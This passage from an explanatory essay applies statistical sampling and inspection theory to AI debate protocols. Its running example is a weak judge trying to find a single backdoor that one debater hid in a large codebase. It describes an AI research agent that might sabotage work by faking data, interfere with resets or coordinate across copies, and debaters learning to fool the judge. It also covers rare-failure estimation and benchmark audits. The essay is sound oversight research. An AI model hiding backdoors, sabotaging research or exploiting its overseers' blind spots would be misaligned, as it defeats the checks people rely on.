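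| 40 | 2,887 | 5.7% |
| 400 | 299 | 45% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this formula to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It derived the formula in a technical manual (IAEA, 1982) and still gave it as the basic formula in its 2022 glossary. Inspectors start from a goal amount, the quantity whose loss they want to detect. In one of the manual's examples, a fuel factory has 12,000 containers with about 20 kg of uranium in each, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty at least 75 containers to steal that much, so d = 75. For a 5% risk of missing the diversion, inspectors need to check 470 containers.

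The diverter could instead take a little from many containers. The inspectors are then more likely to check one of those containers, but the loss is harder to notice.

| How the diverter takes 1,500 kg | Containers affected | How the inspectors could notice | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties containers | 75 | Tipping the container or taking a quick meter reading | 470 |
| Takes 20% from each | 375 | Measuring the contents precisely | 96 |
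| Takes about 0.6% from each | 12,000 | Combining many small differences from the factory's records | Depends on the measurement errors |

Inspectors have to plan for all three strategies, because a diverter could evade a plan designed for only one by using another. Extra measurements help detect the smallest thefts only up to a point, because they average out random errors but not an error that affects every reading in the same direction.

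Splitting the theft between different kinds of container doesn't help the diverter. If 40% of the goal amount comes from one group and 60% from another, the chances of escaping detection are 0.05^0.4 (30%) in the first and 0.05^0.6 (17%) in the second. The chance of escaping in both is the product of the two, which is still 5%.

This kind of sampling works because a single container usually holds only a small part of the goal amount. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, worked out an inspection plan for a model fuel factory with a goal amount of 2,500 kg. The factory received 276 cylinders of 1,450 kg each, and a diverter could have reached the goal amount by taking two, so the plan required inspectors to check 225 of them (82%). Fuel rods held just 2.9 kg each, so inspectors had to check only 459 of 136,710 (0.3%). A backdoor is like a container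 that holds the whole goal amount, so d is 1 and sampling saves almost no work.

### Inspecting by stakes

The judge can inspect every function where a defect would be especially dangerous, just as auditors examine all of their largest items. Similarly, under the American military specification *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, inspectors check critical characteristics on every manufactured item, meaning those where a fault would probably endanger the people who use or maintain the product. They check other characteristics on a sample of items.

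If 100 functions handle logins, payments and software updates, the judge can inspect them all in 25 hours, so a function with a backdoor won't be left out by chance. But anyone hiding a backdoor would then have a good reason to put it in some other function. In many programs, every function runs with the permissions of the whole program, so even a function that formats dates might be able to read passwords.

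A less rigid approach gives every function some chance of inspection and riskier functions a higher chance. The IAEA manual reaches a similar answer by treating an inspection as a game against someone diverting nuclear material, who looks for the best way to escape detection. The inspectors do best by spreading their checks roughly in proportion to the amount of material, so an item with ten times as much material has about ten times the chance of inspection, as long as that chance is small.

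The judge could rate each function in the codebase by the harm a defect in it might cause, with 100 points meaning a disaster. The judge would then inspect a function rated x points with probability 1 − 0.05^(x/100), deciding on each function independently.

| Type of function | Number | Points each | Chance of inspection | Average number inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, payments and updates | 100 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
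| Customer data | 900 | 10 | 26% | 233 |
| Everything else | 39,000 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 117 |

The judge would spend 111 hours inspecting about 445 functions. Any set of defects worth at least 100 points in total would have at most a 5% chance of escaping inspection, whether it was one defect in the login code, ten in the customer data code or 1,000 in the rest of the code. Under the same rule, the judge would have only a 0.3% chance of catching a backdoor in a function rated 0.1.

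The result therefore depends on who assigns the points. A could give a low rating to the function with the backdoor, while B could rate every function at 100 and force the judge to inspect 38,000 of them. The judge could limit the inspections by fixing the total number of points B can assign. With the 22,900 points in the table, the judge would inspect at most about 680 functions on average, however B distributed the points. But B would then have to guess which functions to rate highly.

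Monetary-unit sampling avoids most of this argument because the weights come from recorded amounts, although it too tends to miss items recorded at too low a value. Even nuclear inspectors, who can weigh their items, have to allow for differences within a group. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that the usual formula assumes every item contains the same amount, which is rarely exactly true. A diverter who knows which containers are fullest can reach the goal amount by emptying fewer of them. Similarly, A may know which of the functions rated 0.1 could do the most damage.

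### Allowing no critical defects

Another remedy comes from factories, where a buyer inspects a sample from each batch before accepting it. In accept-on-zero sampling, the buyer rejects the batch if the sample contains any defect. According to Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the US Defense Department adopted such plans to end the habit of paying for a batch that had "passed with two defects" and to make every defect lead to some action.

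The judge should also fail the codebase if the sample contains a backdoor, even if the overall defect rate is only 2%. But this rule doesn't make the judge any more likely to find a backdoor, so a sample of 59 would still miss a single one 99.85% of the time.

Quality Digest reports that the Defense Department would accept batches with defect rates of around 1 to 100 per million. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 100 per million, a buyer would need to inspect about 30,000 items and find no defects. Passing a much smaller sample is consistent with such a rate but doesn't establish it.

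Plant inspectors face the same problem when they look for pests in imported goods. NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, advises that "sampling can never prove that a pest is truly absent". Inspectors can only show that infestation is below some level, at a confidence level chosen in advance, commonly 99% for plants that people will grow and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables or cut flowers. A stricter confidence level is practical when the aim is to detect a moderate rate of defects, but for one backdoor, going from 95% to 99% would take 1,600 more inspections on top of the 38,000.

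### Letting B point to the defect

B can settle the matter in 15 minutes by showing the judge the backdoor. One backdoor doesn't refute A's claim about the defect rate, so the debate needs a separate claim that there are no backdoors.

Unlike a random sample, B can follow suspicious connections through the code and test unusual inputs. A random sample of 300 functions has a 0.75% chance of including a single backdoor, so B is more useful than the sample if it has even a 1% chance of finding the backdoor.

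If B finds no backdoor, how much the judge learns depends on B's skill at finding them. Suppose 10% of similar codebases contain a backdoor and B would find 80% of them. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a backdoor falls from 10% to about 2.2%. If B would find only 20%, it falls to about 8.2%. The judge could measure B's skill by planting backdoors in other codebases, but B might be worse at finding one that A designed to evade B. A shared blind spot would also make the search seem more reassuring than it is.

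B's search is still the best of these remedies for a defect that appears only once. The judge can combine it with full inspection of the most dangerous functions and a random sample weighted by stakes. The random sample gives the judge a small chance of catching a defect B overlooked, even if A has learned how B searches.

### Why a few random bits can expose an error in a proof

Random checks can reliably expose even one error in a mathematical proof if someone first rewrites the proof in a special form. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, proved in 1992, shows that a checker then needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no correct proof of the allowed length, any purported proof fails each check at least half the time, so the chance that it passes ten independent checks is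 less than 1 in 1,000.

The method works by spreading every error over the whole text. A simplified version goes like this:

1. The prover replaces the proof with the values of a polynomial that passes through all its entries. The table includes many extra points between and beyond the original entries.
2. The rules for a valid step become equations. Together they give an error polynomial, E(x), which is zero at every valid step and not zero at an invalid one.
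3. If all N steps are valid, E(x) is divisible by Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − N). The prover supplies the result of this division, Q(x).
4. The checker picks a random x and tests whether E(x) = Z(x) × Q(x).

If even one step is invalid, no polynomial Q can make the two sides identical. Two different polynomials agree at no more points than their degree, the highest power of x in either. If the degree is below 100,000 and x can take 10 million values, one random test exposes the error at least 99% of the time. To prove the full theorem, we must also test that the tables come from polynomials, and add further encoding so that the checker can read a few bits instead of large numbers.

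This would work for a proof in Lean but not for the judge's opinion of a function, which nobody can turn into equations. Also, the random x in the last step usually falls outside the original list, where the polynomial's value is a mixture of all the entries. A computer can apply an equation to that mixture, but a judge can't say whether a mixture of 40,000 functions is sound.

A could still use such a proof to show that it counted its labels correctly, but the proof would also pass if A had labelled the backdoor as sound.

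### When every step has to work

Even without a saboteur, something with a low defect rate may not work. Suppose a hospital's plan for moving to a new building has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free plan is 0.99^200, or 13%. At a 5% error rate, it is about 1 in 28,500.

For a 95% chance that all 200 steps are right, the error rate must be no higher than about 1 in 3,900 per step. No sample from a single 200-step plan could show that the rate is that low, but the judge could inspect the entire plan in 50 hours at 15 minutes per step. If some steps have a backup, the plan can still work despite errors in them, and the judge can concentrate on the steps where any error would stop the move.

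The 13% also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose one plan in ten comes from a careless planner who gets 10% of the steps wrong, and the others contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of plans are flawless. The judge therefore also needs to know whether errors tend to occur together.

### Defects that come in clusters

Software defects may also cluster, for example when one programmer misunderstands a requirement and writes a whole file on that basis. Clustering doesn't bias a sample of individual functions, since each function still has the same chance of selection, but it becomes a problem if the judge draws whole files to save time.

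Suppose the codebase has 2,000 files of 20 functions each, and every function in 100 of the files is defective, so the defect rate is 5%. A judge who draws 60 functions separately has less than a 5% chance of finding no defects. A judge who draws three whole files also inspects 60 functions, but has an 86% chance of finding no defects.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the number of times larger a clustered sample must be to give the same precision as separate draws. For clusters of m items, it is:

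design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here r is the correlation between items in the same cluster. It is 0 if being in the same file makes no difference and 1 if every file is either entirely sound or entirely defective.

In the next table, we assume that the judge draws ten files of 20 functions each. The first function in each file takes 15 minutes to check, and each of the others takes 5 because the judge already understands the file. Checking all 200 functions takes about 18 hours.

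| Correlation within a file | Design effect | Separate functions that would be equally informative | Time to inspect those separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 50 hours |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 145 | 36 hours |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 42 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 hours |

Drawing whole files takes less time than drawing separate functions when the correlation is 0.02, but more when it is 0.2. The judge won't know the correlation in advance, so drawing separate functions is safer unless earlier audits suggest that defects are spread evenly. The international standard for plant inspection, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, gives a separate method for calculating sample sizes when pests cluster within a shipment.

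### Contradictions between units

Some defects appear only when units are compared. If a character dies in one scene of a novel and attends a wedding in a later one, each scene may be fine by itself. A judge who reads 30 random scenes from a 300-scene novel has read 10% of the scenes but can compare only 435 of the 44,850 pairs, so the chance that the sample includes both the death and the wedding is about 1%.

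To check a claim that at most 5% of scenes contradict an earlier one, the judge can still sample scenes at random, but would have to compare each one with everything before it. B can make this much quicker by naming any earlier scene that a sampled scene contradicts, so that the judge only has to read the two together. If B can't name one, the sampled scene counts as sound. B doesn't control which scenes are sampled, so the result still estimates the proportion of scenes that contradict an earlier one, although the estimate will be too low if B misses contradictions.

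In a codebase, the judge can often sample the connections between functions. The 40,000 functions form about 800 million pairs, but most never interact. If each function calls five others, there are 200,000 calls to check. The judge could sample from a list of calls and check whether the calling function sends what the called function expects. If 59 random calls were all correct, the judge could rule out a 5% error rate among calls, just as with functions.

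Other contradictions involve more than two units. Suppose a novel's action takes place over two days, and three scenes each have to happen on a different day from the other two. The two days have room for any two of these scenes but not for all three. The judge can draw this as a graph, with a point for each scene and a line between any two scenes that can't share a day. The timeline works only if the points can be divided into two groups so that no line joins two points in the same group.

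Property testing studies how well small random samples can answer such questions. In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron proved that a tester can pick a random set of points from a graph and check whether they can be divided into two groups with no line joining two points in the same group. The tester always accepts a graph that can be divided this way, and it usually rejects one that would need changes to at least a set share of all pairs of points. The number of points it needs depends on that share but not on the size of the graph, so a longer novel needs no larger sample.

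The guarantee doesn't cover graphs that are only slightly wrong. If the share is 1%, the test is guaranteed to detect a problem in a 300-scene novel only when at least about 450 pairs are changed, so it could easily miss a single plot hole.

The results are also weaker when each point has only a few lines, as in a codebase where each function interacts with a few others. For two groups, Goldreich and Ron showed that the number of checks must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. For three groups, Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan proved that it must grow in proportion to the number of points, so sampling can't save much work. Whether a small sample can detect a contradiction therefore depends on the kind of contradiction as well as how common it is.

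Buhl and colleagues warn of the same flaw in debates, where a debater might define a term one way in one part of an argument and differently in another. Each part could look correct to a judge who sees only that part, even though the whole argument is invalid. They note that cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not penalise it. They hope that future protocols can combine the two methods.

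### When a few failures are tolerable

If inspection can't rule out every dangerous defect, the developers can try to ensure that no single defect does too much damage. Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch takes this approach. It concerns an AI agent that carries out research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking data. The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
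2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising while the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last step depends on strict limits on the agent. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Another version of the system, trained as a checker, debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

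Buhl and colleagues assume that every mistake could be as harmful as possible, because they can't tell which mistakes human judges will miss. They argue that successful sabotage would require many bad actions. Suppose a 12-hour run involves 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being bad, so the average run has 10 bad actions. If sabotage needs 30, the chance that a run has at least that many is about 1 in 4 million. If sabotage needs only one, about 1 run in 22,000 would have too few.

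The independence assumption matters here as much as it did for the hospital's plan. A system trying to cause harm would choose when to make its mistakes. Over 100 runs, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 bad actions, and the system might make them all in one run. The sketch therefore requires the runs to be isolated from each other. According to the sketch, the system might still interfere with the resets, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they all reason alike.

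Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they expect the last step to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They suggest that the errors people overlook may tend to be less serious. That is plausible for accidental mistakes, but a saboteur would try hardest to hide the most harmful action.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Developers who want to know how often a model fails in dangerous ways have the same difficulty as the judge in the backdoor example. A model may answer billions of questions after its release, far more than anyone can test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to become prominent in use.

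The simplest estimate of total failures multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation from 9,000 outputs per model, produced from 90 prompts. If a model had no failures in 9,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.033%. A failure rate at that limit would produce about 333,000 failures over a billion uses.

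Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. With 100 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the design effect is 10.9, so the 9,000 outputs would give only about as much information as 830 independent ones. The paper presents its formula as a first approximation that assumes independent uses under fixed conditions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures among far more queries than developers test. The researchers estimate each test query's probability of producing a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they test more queries, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected after release. This can reveal a risk before any test query has produced a failure, but the forecast may be wrong if real users ask different kinds of questions or the trend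 changes.

Other methods break a rare failure into less rare stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling would take too much computing. One of its methods sets a series of levels that lead towards the failure and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next. If there are six levels and the chance of reaching each one is 1 in 10, the overall probability is 1 in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, the method takes 6,000 samples, while ordinary sampling would take about 3 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

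*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is writing. The method pauses at intervals, uses signals from inside the model to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and gives those answers more of the sampling budget. In the paper's experiments on safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

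These methods could help developers estimate how often an AI system writes backdoors across many pieces of code, but the judge couldn't determine from that rate whether this codebase contains one. The methods that work in stages also need some sign that a failure is getting closer. A backdoor that opens only for one exact 20-character phrase may give no such sign, because the program can respond to 19 correct characters exactly as it does to none.

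## What if the judge is wrong about the sampled items?

Most of the calculations so far assume the judge rules correctly on sampled functions. But a judge who is weaker than the debaters will probably miss some defects and call some sound code faulty. This is a nonsampling risk, so inspecting more functions won't remove it.

### How misjudged items distort the rate

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of defective functions that the judge calls defective, and specificity is the share of sound functions that the judge calls sound. On average, the judge will observe this rate:

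observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The table shows the result for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| True defect rate | Defects the judge recognises | Sound functions the judge calls defective | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% (A's figure) | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 5% (the tolerable rate) | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
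| 8% (B's figure) | 6.4% | 4.6% | 11% |

The codebase's defect rate appears to exceed the 5% limit whichever debater is right. If A's figure were correct, A would pass the rule that allows 4 defects in a sample of 200 about 63% of the time with an accurate judge, but only 0.3% of the time with this one. A larger sample would lower A's chance further, because the observed rate would tend to be closer to 6.5%.

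False alarms cause most of the error in the observed rate because nearly all the functions are sound. If the true defect rate is 2%, three quarters of the functions the judge calls defective are sound. Even if the judge still missed a fifth of the defects, raising its specificity to 99% would lower the two observed rates to 2.6% and 7.3%, which are on the correct sides of the limit.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), this happens when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the judge in the table, that is 20%. If the true rate is lower, the observed rate is too high, and if the true rate is higher, the observed rate is too low.

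Several judges could rule on each function, but the result would depend heavily on how they combined their votes. The next table assumes three judges, each as accurate as the one above, who make mistakes independently.

| Rule for counting a function as defective | Observed rate if A is right | Observed rate if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge calls it defective | 16% | 21% |
| At least two do | 2.5% | 7.8% |
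| All three do | 1.0% | 4.1% |

A majority vote works well here, though it takes three times as many judgments. B's codebase would pass if a complaint counted only when every judge agreed with it, and A's would fail if one judge's complaint were enough.

### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

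true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 6.5%, this gives 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. For 11%, it gives 0.06 / 0.75, or 8%.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than guessing. Dividing by 0.75 magnifies chance errors in the observed rate by a third, and the false alarms add more variation between samples. The judge therefore has to check about 430 functions to tell A's figure from B's, which takes about 107 hours. A perfect judge would need 129 functions and about 32 hours.

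The judge also has to know the two error rates, and the usual way to measure them is to test the judge on items whose status is known. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show how uncertain the corrected estimate can be. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people known not to have HIV. The corrected prevalence had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%.

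The codebase debate has the same problem. If the judge's 95% specificity came from a test on 200 sound functions, the uncertainty in that number alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points, when the margin is only 3 points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten test items of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For a codebase with 2% defects, the best division would be about 27 sound functions for every defective one, because specificity matters much more than sensitivity.

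Sound functions are also harder to find than defective ones. The judge can plant defects or collect old bugs that developers later confirmed, although planted defects may be easier to spot than natural ones. But a function with no reported bugs might have one that nobody has noticed. If 1% of the supposedly sound test functions were defective, the judge would measure a specificity of about 94.3% instead of 95%, and the corrected rate for A's codebase would be 1% instead of 2%.

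The test set doesn't need the same defect rate as the codebase. According to Lee and colleagues, the correction still works if half the test items are defective, as long as the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an item is defective. In practice, that chance may also depend on who produced the item.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two AI judges on answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology answers, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The other judge had a J of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma. The differences were smaller on mathematics. In biology, the harder subject, using the same correction for both models could produce a high-confidence ranking with the less accurate model first. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J, the shared correction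 gave estimates further from the truth than the uncorrected scores.

For the codebase, the test functions should therefore resemble A's code, and the judge should inspect them under the same conditions as the sample. An impossible result can reveal a mismatch. If this judge called only 2% of a very large sample defective, the corrected rate would be −4%, so the specificity must be higher than 95%.

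### Defects the judge has never learned to see

Having several judges vote reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of systematic ones. If none of the judges understands a certain kind of defect, they will all overlook it, and a debater that learns this can choose to make errors of that kind.

Suppose B is right that 8% of the functions are defective, but most of the defects are of a kind the judge rarely notices. The judge's sensitivity is still 80% on the test functions but only 30% on the real codebase. The observed rate is 30% × 8% + 5% × 92%, or 7%, and the correction turns this into 2.7%. The judge would accept a false claim even though the sample was properly drawn and the calculation was correct.

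B could exploit the opposite mistake by learning which harmless oddities the judge mistakes for defects. If B's arguments lowered the judge's specificity from 95% to 92%, A's 2% defect rate would appear as 9.4%, and the correction would reduce that only to 5.9%.

Debaters can learn to fool the judge without planning to. If developers train models on thousands of the judge's verdicts, any habit that happens to fool the judge will be rewarded and become more common. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on a weaker judge's verdicts without a critic.

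In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving considered how to make debate withstand some systematic errors. Irving assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The challenger, B, may overrule the judge on at most a share ε of questions. With unlimited computing power, A can then win if and only if it has an argument that would survive any such set of errors.

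In the codebase example, an ε of 3% lets B overrule the judge on 1,200 of the 40,000 functions. Suppose for simplicity that the judge rules on all of them. If B is right but the judge misses 1,200 of the 3,200 defective functions, the count is 2,000, which is just within the limit, so A would win. B can correct this by overruling the judge on those 1,200 functions. If A is right, B might dishonestly call 1,200 sound functions defective, but that would raise the count only from 800 to 2,000, which is still within the limit.

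This leaves A no margin for an unlucky sample or for the judge's false alarms. An ε of 1% would be safer for A but would protect against only 400 overlooked defects. The judge in the first table is wrong about 5.3% of the functions if the true rate is 2%, so either value of ε would be realistic only with a far more accurate judge.

A claim that depends on a few functions has no such protection. In the comments on the post, a reader objected that B could use its whole allowance on the few answers relevant to one question. For example, B could make a claim about the login function fail by overruling a correct verdict on that function. Like random checks, this method therefore works best for claims about proportions.

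The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without known answers to compare with. The reply suggested giving larger and more expert teams extra time on the same questions. Another option was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection was possible while the system remained useful, but not how often the judges were wrong.

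Irving also points out that "wrong on at most 3% of questions" means little unless you specify which questions. People might be right about 97% of ordinary questions, while trained debaters steer them towards the other 3%. Random sampling partly solves this problem for the codebase, because the debaters can't steer the judge towards particular functions. But if A wrote the code, it could have filled the codebase with defects that the judge overlooks.

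In a general debate, B's list of overruled answers would be too long to write out. The post therefore proposes saving a copy of B before the debate, as in the early version of cross-examination, and asking it whether to reject each answer. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would have to anticipate a great deal before the debate started, and Irving had no solution for that. In the codebase debate, B could publish its list of up to 1,200 functions before the draw.

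### Holding a debate about each sampled function

The judge could also have A and B argue about each sampled function before ruling on it. B might show an input that makes the function fail, or A might explain why an apparent fault is harmless. Random selection would still determine which functions the judge sees.

Debating each function would take longer than inspecting it, but better rulings would reduce the number of functions the judge needs. If debate raised sensitivity from 80% to 95% and specificity from 95% to 99%, the judge would need about 180 functions instead of 430 to tell A's figure from B's. An ordinary inspection takes 15 minutes, so debate would save time overall if it took less than about 35 minutes per function. At an hour each, 180 debates would take 73 hours longer than the 430 inspections.

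The judge could save more time by holding debates only about the sampled functions that A and B disagree about, and inspecting the rest as usual. If A and B disagree about 2,400 functions, about 11 of the 180 sampled functions would need a debate.

The savings disappear if the debates don't make the judge accurate enough. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were right only 57.6% of the time after debate. If a judge had that accuracy on both sound and defective functions, A's figure would appear as 42.7% and B's as 43.6%, and telling them apart would take about 32,000 debates. Software may well be easier to judge than the topics of those debates, but developers should still measure the judge's accuracy after debate before relying on it.

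Debating each function also gives the debaters more chances to exploit the judge's weaknesses. As in the court disputes over individual loans and medical claims, each side has a reason to contest every ruling. The judge could limit this by giving both sides a fixed number of words per function. It could also estimate the remaining error rates by secretly including functions whose status is already known.

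### How well people and tests recognise faulty code

Some evidence on how accurately people judge code comes from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Each task also has a reference fix that a person wrote and the project accepted.

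In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, project maintainers reviewed reference fixes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. If every fix was good enough, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32%. Their true error rate is probably lower, because they may have had good reasons to reject some of the fixes, such as higher standards than when the project accepted them. But the result shows that even experienced people can disagree about whether a piece of code is acceptable.

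A judge with 68% specificity and 80% sensitivity would observe a defect rate of about 33% if one debater's figure were correct and about 36% if the other's were. Telling those rates apart would take about 2,900 inspections, so the judge would need a much narrower definition of a defect than "code a maintainer would reject".

Automated tests also pass some faulty code and fail some working code. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that code can pass all the provided tests while adding new bugs that the tests don't cover. In one SWE-bench task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

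OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 93 reviewers and cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the selected tasks still had errors.

The later audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure. To find out why models still failed, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task description.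 The other 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. Flawed tasks are more likely to end up in that group, because a model will often fail a task whose tests reject correct answers. That is about 82 flawed tasks out of the full 500, so the overall rate would be 16.4% if the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, and 20% if 5% of those were flawed.

Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's 5–10%. This may be partly because OpenAI's reviewers concentrated on tasks that already looked suspicious, and a report from any one of them led to another check. They may also have defined a serious flaw more broadly. A larger sample wouldn't resolve either difference in method. The three original reviewers had approved every task in the set, so using several reviewers hadn't made their errors negligible.

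### When people and AI reviewers disagree

OpenAI initially recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran tests and explored the code several times before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

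The agents and researcher classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while the engineers classed 249 (34.1%). The engineers were especially likely to report tests that checked too little, which they considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

Neither review can show whether the engineers were better at finding faults or just quicker to report them. The engineers formed their own opinion first but could then consult the automated analysis, so the two reviews weren't fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both percentages leave out any broken tasks among them.

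Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that incomplete work can pass. A judge counting all tasks with faulty tests would include these, but a judge counting only tasks that fail correct solutions would leave many of them out.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

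Humanity's Last Exam tests AI models with 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 29% of its biology and chemistry questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI analysis, and that the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully.

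The exam's makers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), responded in *Humanity's Last Exam* with lower figures, which measured how often expert reviewers disagreed with the official answer. Later, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined physics questions from the exam, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions.

| Review | Questions covered | What counted as a fault | Share of questions |
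|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Wrong or misleading according to published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 selected physics questions | Wrong or physically impossible answer | 16% |
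| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | No reviewer could approve the item unchanged | 73% |

The 73% in the last row is a poor estimate of how many answers are wrong. Zhai and colleagues, from Alibaba and its Qwen team, approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had correct answers and faults only in their explanations, which don't affect a model's score. The uncertain questions may be sound too, but the reviewers couldn't settle them without more expertise or extra assumptions.

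Their test results allow a better comparison. Seven models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 8 to 12 points on the full exam. If the changed questions account for the whole rise, they make up about a quarter of the exam. The higher scores, which Zhai and colleagues treat as evidence that their revisions were right, are weaker evidence than they look. The team had also used AI models' answers to help find the flawed questions, which made the revised answers more likely to agree with the models.

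The physics figure applies to a narrow group of questions. The researchers started with 228 questions, then removed those with images, those without a single exact answer and those that didn't need several steps of reasoning. They found that 16 of the remaining 99 had faulty answers. Zhai and colleagues had more trouble with physics. Of the physics questions they didn't approve unchanged, they left about two thirds as uncertain.

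FutureHouse and the exam's makers covered slightly different subjects, since the makers included health, but that probably explains little of the gap between 29% and 18%. Their criteria differed more. An answer can be misleading, or conflict with one published paper, without most experts rejecting it. Experts can also agree with a wrong answer, particularly if they have little time to check it. The makers reported that their figure would be 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to dispute an answer. So even if everyone agreed on which questions to review, whether at most 20% of the answers are disputed would depend on the voting rule.
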